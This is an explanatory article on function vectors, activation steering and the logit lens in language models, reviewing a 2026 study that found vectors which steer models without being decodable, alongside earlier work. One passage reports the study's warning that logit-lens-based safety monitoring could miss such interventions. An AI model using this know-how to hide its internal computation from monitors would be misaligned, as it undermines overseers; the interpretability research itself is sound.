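# Function vectors that steer a language model without being decodable by the logit lens

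## Function vectors, steering and the logit lens

A function vector is a list of numbers that makes a language model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, when researchers add it to the model's internal activations. The logit lens is a way of reading those activations as words before the model has finished computing its output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reported tasks on which a function vector steers the model to the right answer but the logit lens doesn't find that answer in the activations. This conflicts with a common view of how neural networks store information, which implies that if a vector gets a model to output "Paris", the lens should find "Paris" at some point before the output. How surprising the result is depends in particular on which vector researchers add, where in the computation they add it, and what the lens then reads.

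### One prompt, layer by layer

A capable language model continues the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, up →" with "down". The two worked pairs are enough for it to do this without a named task or any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call the worked pairs demonstrations. The prompt "up →" alone is a zero-shot prompt, which doesn't specify the task.

The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a vector to each token's position. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in Nadaf's study, that vector has 4,096 entries. A stack of layers, 32 in that model, then revises the vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to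 it, so a single running vector passes through the whole model at each position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. That running vector is the residual stream. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last position as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the perceptron's output in layer $\ell$ and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer.

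The model predicts the next token using only the vector at the last position, here the final arrow, after the last layer. It normalises that vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. For "down" to get the highest score, information about the word "up" and about what the demonstrations have in common must reach the arrow's position, and only attention heads can move it there.

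### Two recipes for a function vector

Todd and colleagues first ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on many antonym prompts with demonstrations. They averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12, then added that average to runs on new words without demonstrations. The model then produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average therefore contained information about the task, but presumably also about other things, such as the punctuation and layout of the prompts. Todd and colleagues next looked for the part that makes the model perform the task.

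They looked among the attention heads. For each head they computed its mean output $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ over intact prompts for task $t$. Then they spoiled the prompts by pairing each input with a random output, so that the demonstrations no longer defined any task. While the model ran on a spoiled prompt $\tilde p$, they swapped in one head's mean output from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

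$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. Averaging it over prompts and over all tasks gives each head a single number. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept the ten heads with the highest numbers, out of 448, as the set $\mathcal{A}$. The function vector is the sum of their mean outputs:

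$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The same ten heads serve every task, and only their averaged outputs change between tasks. Across six tasks, adding $v_t$ at layer 9 of GPT-J raised accuracy on zero-shot prompts from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding the plain layer average raised it to 9.5%. These figures count only queries that the model gets right given ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

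Nadaf used a cheaper recipe, which skips the search for heads. It takes the mean residual stream with demonstrations and subtracts the mean without them:

$$\text{FV}_{t,k,\ell} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{(pos)}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{(neg)}}\big]$$

The index $k$ stands for the template, the wording around an input, such as "The capital of {X} is". Nadaf used 15 correct demonstrations for the positive side and 15 zero-shot prompts for the negative side, and read both at the final token. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sides share and leaves everything the demonstrations changed up to layer $\ell$. This includes the task but may also include side effects, such as settling the answer format.

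The name "function vector" is used for two different objects. The head-sum vector contains only the output of a few selected heads, while the mean-difference vector contains the output of every head and perceptron up to the layer where Nadaf took it. It is reasonable to guess, but not to assume, that a finding about one also holds for the other.

### Adding a vector and overwriting one

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

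$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The layers above $\ell$ process the altered vector as they would any other. A forward pass with the vector added is a steered run, and the same pass without it is an unsteered run. Nadaf counts a task as steerable on a given model when mean accuracy in steered runs exceeds 0.10.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a similar method with an important difference. Theirs was activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another. They gave a model demonstrations (Apple → Red, Lime → Green) followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and took the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer $L$ as the task vector, $\theta$. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with $\theta$.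 Over 18 tasks, the patched runs kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, whereas runs without demonstrations or a patch reached only 10–20%. The patch also overrode conflicting demonstrations. When the prompt contained past-tense examples and the arrow's vector was replaced with a task vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

In the notation above, Hendel and colleagues set $h'_L = \theta$. This overwrites whatever the first $L$ layers had gathered at the arrow, including anything about "Corn", so the later layers have to retrieve the word again from its own position. Adding a vector keeps the existing contents and shifts them by an amount the experimenter chooses. Overwriting therefore shows that a complete state, which the model reached by itself in another run, is enough to set the task, while steering shows that it is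 enough to add a displacement to whatever is already there. Neither explains how the later layers turn the vector into behaviour, and in 2025 *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* still described the mechanism as poorly understood.

### The logit lens

The unembedding normally acts once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies it early. For any layer $\ell$,

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

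where Norm is the model's own final normalisation and $W_U$ its unembedding (plus a bias term, if the model has one). The result is a score for every token, as if the computation had stopped at layer $\ell$. The method has no parameters of its own and needs no training.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 to observe how predictions form inside GPT-2. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the decoded distributions in GPT-2 converged more or less steadily on the final answer over successive layers. The logit lens gives only a partial view, because an activation can hold information that scores over tokens do not express.

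Belrose and colleagues also give a derivation that makes the limits of the method plain. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, the model's final scores are a function of the vector at layer $\ell$ and of all the updates that follow. Writing $u_k$ for the update that layer $k$ makes, and $L$ from here on for the last layer,

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\Big)\, W_U$$

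The logit lens is this expression with the sum set to zero. It gives the output the model would produce if every later layer added nothing.

A steering vector added at layer 4 can change the output in two ways. It can pass directly through the residual stream to the unembedding and raise some token scores by itself, which is its direct effect. It can also change what layers 5 to 32 compute. The total effect is the whole change in the output from both. The logit lens, applied at layer 4, measures only the direct effect, so it could show almost nothing for a vector with a huge total effect but a negligible direct one.

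Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens gave poor results on several model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and they built the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer. A claim that something is decodable therefore has to specify the decoder. Nadaf's main criterion is top-10 accuracy, the share of examples whose correct first token is among the ten highest-scored tokens. A task counts as decodable by the logit lens when that share exceeds 0.10 at the best layer.

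The logit lens sets the updates from later layers to zero. No layers follow the last one, so the lens there gives exactly the model's next-token distribution in every run. If a run gives "Paris" the highest probability as the next token, the lens at the last layer ranks "Paris" first. This holds only for the next token. If the model goes on to write "the city of Paris", the lens at that position will show "the".

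### What the lens is pointed at

Someone who reports whether the logit lens decoded an answer may have applied the lens to any of three things, and the last-layer identity has different implications for each.

One is the vector itself. Todd and colleagues decoded their function vectors in this way. The vector for naming capitals came out as "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the vector for translating English into French came out as nonsense. Such a reading estimates the direct effect, with no input word involved. No identity constrains it, because a function vector is not the final state of any run. (Hendel and colleagues decoded their task vectors too, but a task vector is a whole intermediate state from a run with demonstrations, so the list reflects everything present at that arrow.)

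The lens can also read an unsteered run. For the prompt "The capital of France is", it then shows how highly each layer's vector ranks "Paris" without steering. Nadaf's central comparison sets this reading against the success of steering, so the two numbers come from different forward passes. If the answer's first token is not near the top of the lens's ranking at any layer of the unsteered run, it is not near the top of the unsteered model's output either, because the lens reading at the last layer is that output. The steered run can still get the answer right, since the vector is meant to change the output.

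When the logit lens is applied to a steered run, the first token the model outputs must appear at the final layer. The only open question is how many layers earlier it becomes visible.

When the task is to name a country's capital, researchers add the same function vector whether the prompt contains France or Italy. The vector is averaged over many inputs, so it cannot by itself encode "Paris" for one and "Rome" for the other. At most, it could favour capital cities in general or encode something about the task that corresponds to no particular word. In Hendel and colleagues' study, the top ten tokens decoded from the LLaMA 13B task vector for capitals include possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Madrid", and also "capital", which describes the task. A test that counts only the correct answer would ignore "capital", so a layer could represent the task well and still fail.

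### Why a steering direction should be readable

The expectation that steering and reading go together comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) found that the hypothesis was used in three senses. In the subspace sense, differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" all lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe (a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations) can recover the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

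Park and colleagues then proved that these are connected. In their setting the probability of a next word $y$ after a context $x$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the model's vector for the context and $\gamma(y)$ is the word's row in the unembedding. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the direction shared by all the male-to-female word differences. If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are

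$$\kappa\, \lambda^\top \bar\gamma$$

for some positive number $\kappa$ that depends on the word pair. This makes $\bar\gamma$ a reading direction. A second vector, $\bar\lambda$, is the steering direction: adding $c\bar\lambda$ to $\lambda$ makes "queen" more probable as $c$ grows and does not shift, say, the balance between English and French. A lemma links the two by showing that $\bar\lambda^\top \bar\gamma > 0$. Put $\lambda + c\bar\lambda$ into the log-odds and they rise by $\kappa c\, \bar\lambda^\top \bar\gamma$, which is positive whenever $c$ is. In this setting one cannot steer a concept without moving its reading. Park and colleagues go further and define a "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles under which the two directions coincide.

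The proofs, however, concern the last layer, because the unembedding acts directly on $\lambda(x)$. No computation follows that layer, so the direct effect is the total effect. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* and warn against using the theorems to support claims about intermediate layers. They also distinguish two claims that the literature tends to conflate: that a feature is linearly decodable from a representation, and that the model uses that representation to produce its output. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a related distinction between features that a model represents linearly and features that a linear decoder can access.

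Still, there were grounds for extending the idea to earlier layers. Lee and colleagues note that experiments have tended to find the clearest linear structure, and the most effective linear interventions, in the middle of the network, and that nobody has yet explained why. But much of the evidence about what can be read from activations comes from trained probes, whose accuracy depends on how the labels are defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". The logit lens doesn't allow a choice of labels, because its only categories are the tokens in the vocabulary.

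Function vectors are added well before the last layer (layer 9 of 28 in Todd and colleagues' work on GPT-J), where the proofs do not apply. Nadaf took the linear representation hypothesis as the assumption behind additive steering and tested it at these earlier layers. If adding a direction at an early layer reliably makes a model name the capital of France, applying the model's unembedding to the residual stream should reveal "Paris" at some layer.

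## What the 2026 comparison of steering and decoding found

Nadaf tested this expectation in April 2026 on 12 tasks and six language models, and has since revised the study. Nadaf originally set out to explain why some function vectors fail, and predicted that where steering failed, the logit lens would still find the answer in the activations. In those cases, the model would have the information but the vector wouldn't elicit it. Contrary to this prediction, only three of the 72 combinations of task and model were decodable but not steerable, while ten were steerable but not decodable.

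### The tasks, the wordings and the scores

The six models are the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The base versions have only learned to continue text, while the instruct versions were trained further by their developers to follow instructions. Before running any of the models, Nadaf recorded a predicted range for steering accuracy on each task. The table shows those ranges beside the results.

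| Task | What the model must produce | Predicted accuracy | Steered accuracy (mean of six models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | a word with the opposite meaning | 0.45–0.60 | 0.813 |
| Synonym | a word with a similar meaning | 0.20–0.40 | 0.434 |
| Hypernym | the category a thing belongs to | 0.25–0.45 | 0.508 |
| Country capital | the capital city | 0.40–0.65 | 0.667 |
| English to Spanish | the Spanish word | 0.25–0.50 | 0.856 |
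| Object colour | the typical colour | 0.30–0.55 | 0.573 |
| Past tense | the past form of a verb | 0.35–0.55 | 0.914 |
| Plural | the plural of a noun | 0.30–0.50 | 0.958 |
| Capitalise | the word in capital letters | 0.00–0.05 | 0.473 |
| First letter | the word's first letter | 0.05–0.20 | 0.632 |
| Reverse word | the word spelled backwards | 0.00–0.08 | 0.126 |
| Sentiment flip | the input with the opposite sentiment | 0.00–0.05 | 0.112 |

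On every task, steering succeeded at a rate above the predicted range. Nadaf had included the capitalise and first-letter tasks as negative controls, expecting steering to fail, but it worked about half the time or more on both. This left fewer failures to explain with the logit lens than the study was designed for.

Each task has eight templates in four styles. For capitals, they include "The capital of {X} is" (natural), "country_capital: {X} →" (symbolic), "What is the capital of {X}?" (question) and "For the country {X}, the capital is" (formal). Unlike a prompt such as "up →", these templates state the task in words, so an unsteered model can fail even if it has identified the task. For example, it may continue "The capital of France is" with a description of the city instead of its name.

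Nadaf built the positive prompts for the mean difference by placing five worked pairs, in the same template, before each of 15 inputs. The negative prompts used the same inputs without worked pairs. In a 32-layer model this gave 1,536 vectors, one at each of 16 layers for every template of every task. Nadaf then added the vectors at a range of strengths to bare prompts for 50 test inputs, covering about 98,000 configurations per model. The model wrote up to five tokens (three for first letters, ten for sentiment), always choosing the token with the highest score, and Nadaf checked whether the answer was correct. A template's score is the best accuracy that any layer and strength achieved, so it measures what steering can do with well-chosen settings.

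To test decoding, Nadaf applied the logit lens to unsteered runs on bare prompts and measured top-10 accuracy. When a question had several good answers, as with synonyms, hypernyms and colours, the first token of any of them counted as correct. In the sentiment flip task, a rewritten phrase can begin with almost any word, so Nadaf instead tested whether the activation leaned towards positive or negative words. Guessing would score about 0.5 on this two-way choice.

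### Where steering and decoding disagreed

With the threshold at 0.10 for both steering and decoding, the 72 combinations divide as follows:

| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable** | 58 | 3 |
| **Not decodable** | 10 | 1 |

Steering and decoding agreed in 59 of the 72 combinations, so the common expectation that they go together was right about four times in five. Nadaf's finding concerns which of the two succeeded more often in the other 13.

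The counts depend on each task's best template, although the study applies the same 0.10 threshold to the mean over templates when it selects tasks for other analyses. Hypernyms on Llama base, for instance, count as steerable because one template reached 0.40, while the mean over all eight was 0.085. These are the ten combinations that were steerable but not decodable:

| Model | Task | Steered, best template | Steered, mean of eight templates | Lens, best layer |
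|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Country capital | 0.88 | 0.665 | 0.056 |
| Llama base | First letter | 0.46 | 0.357 | 0.000 |
| Llama base | Object colour | 0.48 | 0.357 | 0.024 |
| Llama base | Hypernym | 0.40 | 0.085 | 0.023 |
| Llama instruct | First letter | 0.96 | 0.777 | 0.047 |
| Gemma instruct | First letter | 1.00 | 0.748 | 0.081 |
| Gemma instruct | Object colour | 0.90 | 0.575 | 0.059 |
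| Mistral instruct | Country capital | 0.54 | 0.265 | 0.056 |
| Mistral instruct | Object colour | 0.88 | 0.688 | 0.071 |
| Mistral instruct | Synonym | 0.44 | 0.367 | 0.091 |

Only five of the 12 tasks appear in the table, and first letters and object colours make up six of its ten rows. Gemma base and Mistral base don't appear at all. Plurals and past tenses, the tasks on which steering worked best, are absent because the lens decoded their answers too. The lens's failures on steerable tasks are therefore concentrated in a few tasks and some models.

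The three combinations of the predicted kind are weak evidence for the prediction. Two are reverse word on the Mistral models, where the lens scored 0.138 and steering scored 0.08 and 0.06, all close to the threshold. The third is sentiment flip on Mistral base, where the lens scored 0.417 on a measure where guessing gives about 0.5. Nadaf also claims that steering scores higher than the lens on every model for every task except sentiment flip. The two reverse-word cases contradict this, though the claim is true of most of the results.

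### Country capitals on Llama base

The capitals task on Llama base is Nadaf's main worked example. Without steering, the model gives the right capital for 8% of bare prompts and 84% after five demonstrations, so it can produce most of the capitals but seldom does without demonstrations.

The function vector recovers nearly all of this ability. At layer 4, the vector from the template "country_capital: {X} →" raises accuracy on that template to 0.88, slightly higher than with the demonstrations. Accuracy is lower with other wordings, at 0.86 for "The capital of {X} is", 0.34 for "capital({X}) =" and 0.22 for "{X}'s capital city is". The mean over all eight wordings is 0.665.

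In the unsteered runs, the correct capital is among the lens's top ten tokens less than 1% of the time at layers 1 to 20. The figure rises slightly in the late layers, to a peak of 5.6% at layer 32. Nadaf subtracts this peak from the best template's 88% and reports a gap of 82 percentage points. If the mean over templates is used instead, the gap is still 61 points.

The lens at layer 32, the last layer, gives the model's own output, so the 0.056 means that the unsteered model rarely ranks the right capital among its ten most likely next tokens. Its accuracy is slightly higher, at 0.08, presumably because an answer can appear anywhere in the five tokens it writes, while the lens checks only one position. The example therefore shows that a vector at layer 4 can bring out an answer that the unsteered model was not about to give. It doesn't show that the answer stays hidden from the lens once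 the vector is in place, because the lens figure comes from runs without the vector.

The gap is even wider for first letters on Llama instruct, at 91 points, with a best steered accuracy of 0.96 and a lens peak of 0.047. Unsteered accuracy on this task is 0.27, far above the lens peak, so steering cannot account for the whole gap. Five demonstrations raise accuracy to only 0.38, even though the vector comes from prompts with five demonstrations. The search over layers and strengths may explain part of the vector's advantage over demonstrations, which had no comparable tuning.

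Instruct models were generally easier to steer than base models. Their mean steered accuracy was higher by 0.21 for Llama, 0.09 for Gemma and 0.07 for Mistral.

### From one wording to another

If a vector captures the task itself, it should also work on prompts that are worded differently. Nadaf tested this by taking the vector from one template and adding it to prompts in each of the other seven. Each of the 12 tasks has 56 ordered pairs of templates, which gives 672 pairs per model and 4,032 across all models.

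Most vectors that worked on their own template worked nearly as well on others. For tasks above the 0.10 threshold, changing the template reduced accuracy by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. A vector's accuracy on its own template was the best predictor of its accuracy on other templates, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93 across the six models. When transfer failed, the cause was usually a weak vector rather than a mismatch between two wordings. On Llama base, "The opposite of {X} is" yielded an antonym vector with an accuracy of 0.90, while "{X} has the opposite meaning of" yielded one with an accuracy of 0.10.

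Part of that correlation must come from the tasks, since plurals are easy and reversed words are hard on every template. But the tasks cannot account for all of it, because on Llama base they explain 40% of the variance in transfer accuracy, while the correlation of 0.87 corresponds to about 76% (the two analyses may not cover exactly the same pairs). The quality of the individual vector seems to matter within tasks as well.

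The style of a template's wording made no detectable difference to accuracy. On Llama base, vectors had a mean accuracy of 0.424 on other templates of the same style and 0.438 on templates of a different style. The differences on the other five models were similarly small, and none was statistically significant. Nadaf takes this as evidence that a function vector holds an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on surface form.

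However, all eight templates ask for a short open answer, so the evidence covers a narrow range of formats. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared open-ended questions with multiple-choice ones and found that function vectors from the two formats were nearly orthogonal, even when both targeted the same concept. Those vectors consist of attention-head outputs, whereas Nadaf used mean differences. Still, rewording a question is a much smaller change than making it multiple-choice, so robustness to rewording does not imply robustness to a change of format.

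### Similar vectors do not transfer better

One might also expect two templates to yield similar vectors when they convey the same task, and similar vectors to be interchangeable. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Nadaf asked how much it adds to a prediction of transfer accuracy that already takes the task into account:

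$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{task}+\cos} - R^2_{\text{task}}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variance in transfer accuracy that the predictors explain. The task alone explains 40% to 59% of it, depending on the model. Adding cosine similarity raises that by at most 1.1 percentage points, and by only 0.2 on Mistral instruct.

This overturned Nadaf's own earlier result. A preliminary study of three tasks on the two Llama models had found a negative correlation between cosine similarity and transfer accuracy ($r = -0.572$ on Llama base and $-0.361$ on Llama instruct), which suggested that more similar vectors transferred worse. But the correlation appeared only when the tasks were pooled. Within each task it vanished or turned positive, an example of Simpson's paradox.

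The cause was the choice of tasks. The vectors for two of the three, capitalise and sentiment flip, almost never worked, with accuracies of 0.00 and 0.02 on Llama base, so all their points sat at the bottom of the plot. If these vectors are also more alike than those for a task where steering works, a line through all the points slopes downwards, even though similarity has no effect within any task.

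With 12 tasks, the pooled correlation on Llama base fell to +0.013. It was between +0.058 and +0.126 on Llama instruct and the two Gemma models, but stayed negative on the two Mistral models, at −0.199 and −0.187. Nadaf attributes the Mistral figures to the mix of tasks, and the average correlation within tasks on Mistral instruct is indeed positive (+0.139). The details of the explanation are less convincing, because it holds that easy tasks combine high similarity with high transfer, which by itself would raise the correlation.

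Capitalise was one of the tasks that failed in the preliminary study. Its steered accuracy on Llama base was 0.00 in that study but 0.413 in the larger one, so the earlier failure was evidently not a fixed property of the model.

The results rule out cosine similarity as a general test of whether a vector will transfer, but they don't support Nadaf's stronger conclusion that it carries no information about transfer once the task is known. The regression fits a single slope for all tasks, so opposite relations in different tasks can cancel out. On Llama base, the correlation within a task is −0.348 for first letters and +0.284 for capitalise, and on Mistral instruct it reaches +0.589 for object colours. The analysis also seems to pool layers, because its 10,752 data points for a 32-layer model equal 672 pairs times 16 layers. How well a vector steers depends on the layer, and the similarity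 between templates may too, so pooling could obscure a relation that holds within a single layer.

Nadaf also counts individual pairs with a cosine above 0.80 and a transfer accuracy below 0.40. These counts are hard to use because, for Llama base, the revised study lists 6,657 such pairs but only 4,470 pairs with high similarity, even though the first group should be a subset of the second.

### What Nadaf concludes, and the limits of the study

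Nadaf concludes that the linear representation hypothesis combines two separate claims, one about decoding and one about steering, and that the steering claim can hold where the decoding claim fails. On this account, a function vector carries an instruction for later layers to execute, not the answer itself. In support, Nadaf notes that even highly effective vectors decode to unrelated tokens. Nadaf also warns that safety monitoring with tools like the logit lens could miss this kind of intervention.

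The April version relied on the logit lens alone. It left the tuned lens for future work, on the grounds that a decoder with learned parameters may pick up patterns of its own. The revision added a tuned lens, which recovered one of 14 steerable-only cases, and a small neural-network probe, which recovered five of ten. (The two checks start from different totals because the tuned-lens analysis classifies 14 combinations as steerable only, where the main matrix has ten.)

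Two other changes between the April version and the revision affect how far the details can be trusted. The versions describe the negative prompts differently, which matters because different negative prompts would give a different vector. The revision specifies the same 15 inputs without demonstrations. Some secondary results also changed a lot. In one test, Nadaf patched activations between runs with vectors from different templates and measured how much accuracy returned. For antonyms on Mistral base, the April version reports complete recovery, while the revision reports 0.07. The steering accuracies are practically identical in both versions.

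The study has a single author, Nadaf. The website of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 lists the abstract without naming a track or workshop, so the listing doesn't show what kind of review the study went through.

Nadaf names several limits of the study. All the tasks have answers of one or a few tokens, and open-ended writing may behave differently. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent information in a form closer to the unembedding, which would narrow the gap. Nadaf tests only mean-difference vectors and uses no adversarial templates. In the April version, Nadaf also acknowledges that the logit lens may fail at early layers because the activations there are not yet in a form the final unembedding can decode.

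## The view that function vectors carry instructions rather than answers

Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to function references in a computer program. One part of a program can pass such a reference to another part, which then runs the function. The reference contains none of the function's results. On their account, the vector for naming capitals triggers a procedure that later layers apply to whatever country is in the prompt, and the vector itself doesn't contain "Paris". Nadaf reached the same conclusion. If this is right, the logit lens doesn't decode an answer from a function vector because later layers haven't computed one yet.

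### What a projection leaves out

Let $h$ be the residual stream at the last position of a prompt, at the layer where researchers add the vector $v$. Let $F(h)$ be the sum of everything that later layers add at that position, including what attention heads bring in from earlier positions, such as the name of the country. Leaving out the final normalisation, the scores are $[h + F(h)]\,W_U$ in the unsteered run and $[h + v + F(h+v)]\,W_U$ in the steered run. Subtracting one from the other gives the total effect:

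$$\Delta = \underbrace{v\,W_U}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{[F(h+v) - F(h)]\,W_U}_{\text{response of later layers}}$$

Pointing the logit lens at the vector itself, also called projecting it onto the vocabulary, yields only the first term.

The two terms don't add up exactly, because the model normalises the final vector before the unembedding by dividing it by a measure of its size, and steering changes that size. But all the words in a run share the same divisor, so it hardly affects their ranking.

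The direct effect doesn't depend on $h$, so it changes the score of "Paris" by the same amount whether the prompt is about France or Italy. If steering raises the score of "Paris" more on one prompt than on the other, the difference must come from later layers. Those layers must also be nonlinear, because with a linear $F$ the second term would reduce to $F(v)\,W_U$, which is the same for every prompt.

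### A model with five numbers

As an illustration, suppose a toy model's residual stream has five entries: one each for "hot", "cold", "up" and "down", and a fifth called $t$. The unembedding uses the first four as the words' scores and gives $t$ zero weight. A single later layer adds $2 \times t \times$ (a word's value) to the value of that word's opposite. The steering vector is $v = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, so adding it sets $t$ to 1.

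| Input | Steered? | Before the later layer (hot, cold, up, down, $t$) | After it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | no | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | hot |
| hot | yes | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 | cold |
| up | no | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | up |
| up | yes | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 | down |

The vector projects to zero on all four words. Right after the vector is added, the logit lens still gives "hot" for the first input. The whole change comes from the later layer, which adds 2 to "cold" for the first input and 2 to "down" for the other. The same vector would also turn "cold" into "hot".

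Todd and colleagues use this last property to argue that a function vector is not simply a fixed offset between words, like the difference between "king" and "queen". If adding $v$ to the representation of "hot" gave that of "cold", and adding it to "cold" gave "hot", then $2v$ would be zero, and so would $v$. A fixed offset therefore cannot represent antonyms, but a single function vector makes GPT-J produce them.

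### Rebuilding a vector from its words

Todd and colleagues also tested whether the words in a function vector could account for its effect. They first decoded each vector $v_t$ with the logit lens and turned the scores into probabilities. They kept only the $k$ most probable tokens, and call the resulting distribution $Q_{t,k}$. Then they searched for a new vector that decodes to the same distribution:

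$$\hat v_{t,k} = \arg\min_v \; \text{CE}\big(Q_{t,k},\, D(v)\big)$$

Here $D(v)$ is the distribution that a vector $v$ decodes to, and CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. Todd and colleagues rebuilt the vectors once using the top 100 tokens and once using all 50,000 or so, then added the rebuilt vectors to zero-shot prompts. If a function vector worked by favouring its top words, a vector that favours the same words by the same amounts should work equally well.

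| Task | Top five tokens of the original vector | Original | Rebuilt from top 100 | Rebuilt from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | fragments and symbols, such as "masc" and "embr" | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
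| Past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The rebuilt vectors matched their target distributions almost perfectly, but steered much worse than the originals. Average accuracy over the six tasks fell from 52.2% with the original vectors to 16.9% with those rebuilt using the top 100 tokens. On antonyms, capitalisation and French, GPT-J scored about 5.5% with the rebuilt vectors, which is its average accuracy without steering.

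Matching all the tokens raised the average to 32.7%, but this isn't good evidence that the vectors work through words. The full distribution has far more entries than the vector, which has only a few thousand. If two vectors agree on every token's score, they must be nearly identical, so matching the whole vocabulary nearly copies the original, whatever it contains. This would explain why the French vector, whose top tokens are nonsense, recovered almost all its accuracy. The copies presumably fall short because cross-entropy gives little weight to improbable tokens.

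The result was different for capitals, where a vector built only to decode to the original's top 100 tokens reached 58.1% accuracy, 70% of the original's. It beat the vector built to match the full decoding, but both figures varied widely between runs (by 18.5 and 15.1 points), so the difference may be due to chance. For this task at least, the function vector may work partly by favouring the names of cities. Todd and colleagues accept that some of a function vector's effect may come from favouring certain words in this way.

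The test could exaggerate the losses. The decoder normalises its input, so a match doesn't determine the rebuilt vector's length, and a vector of the wrong length may steer badly for that reason alone. Todd and colleagues don't report the lengths. But length can't explain all the losses, since the full match for French worked nearly as well as the original vector.

### Readable and unreadable function vectors

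Nadaf projected mean-difference vectors onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were correct outputs for any input in the task. The average share ranged from 0.003 on Llama instruct to 0.035 on Mistral instruct, or fewer than two tokens in 50. On Llama base, the past-tense vectors steer with a mean accuracy of 0.89 but project to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". The antonym vectors on the same model project to "nts", "ible" and "ward".

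Nadaf names one partial exception, the first-letter task. On Llama base, about 82% of that vector's top tokens were relevant to the task, mostly single characters. They weren't the right letter for each word, because an averaged vector can't contain that. Nadaf's average over 12 tasks for Llama base is 0.004, but one task at 0.82 would raise it to at least 0.068, so the 82% must come from a looser count or a selected layer.

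Nadaf calls the projections "universally incoherent" and says that they replicate what Todd and colleagues found on six tasks, but the two studies conflict. Todd and colleagues found that most of their vectors decode to words from the task's output vocabulary, as the table shows for capitals, past tenses and plurals. The pattern continued in 12 further tasks. The vector for matching athletes to sports decoded to "basketball", "football" and "soccer", and the vector for matching products to companies decoded to "Microsoft", "Motorola" and "Samsung". The clearest failures were translation into German and Spanish. Todd and colleagues did find that the top words are usually not enough to rebuild a working vector, but this doesn't mean that the words make no sense.

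The studies may conflict because they extract their vectors differently. The ten attention heads that Todd and colleagues use attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, so their combined output probably includes something like an average of those answers. Todd and colleagues subtract nothing from this output. Hendel and colleagues subtract nothing from their vectors either, and those also decode to relevant words. Nadaf subtracts the average activation on bare prompts, which already name the task, as in "The capital of France is". If that wording alone makes the model more likely to output capital cities, that tendency is present in both sets of activations and the subtraction removes it.

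The discrepancy could also come from differences in the models or in the layers that contribute to the vectors. Nadaf's count is also strict, because a past-tense verb presumably counts only if it is an answer to one of the task's 90 pairs, but this can't explain fragments like "deo". The obvious test would be to project both kinds of vector from the same model and prompts, which neither study did.

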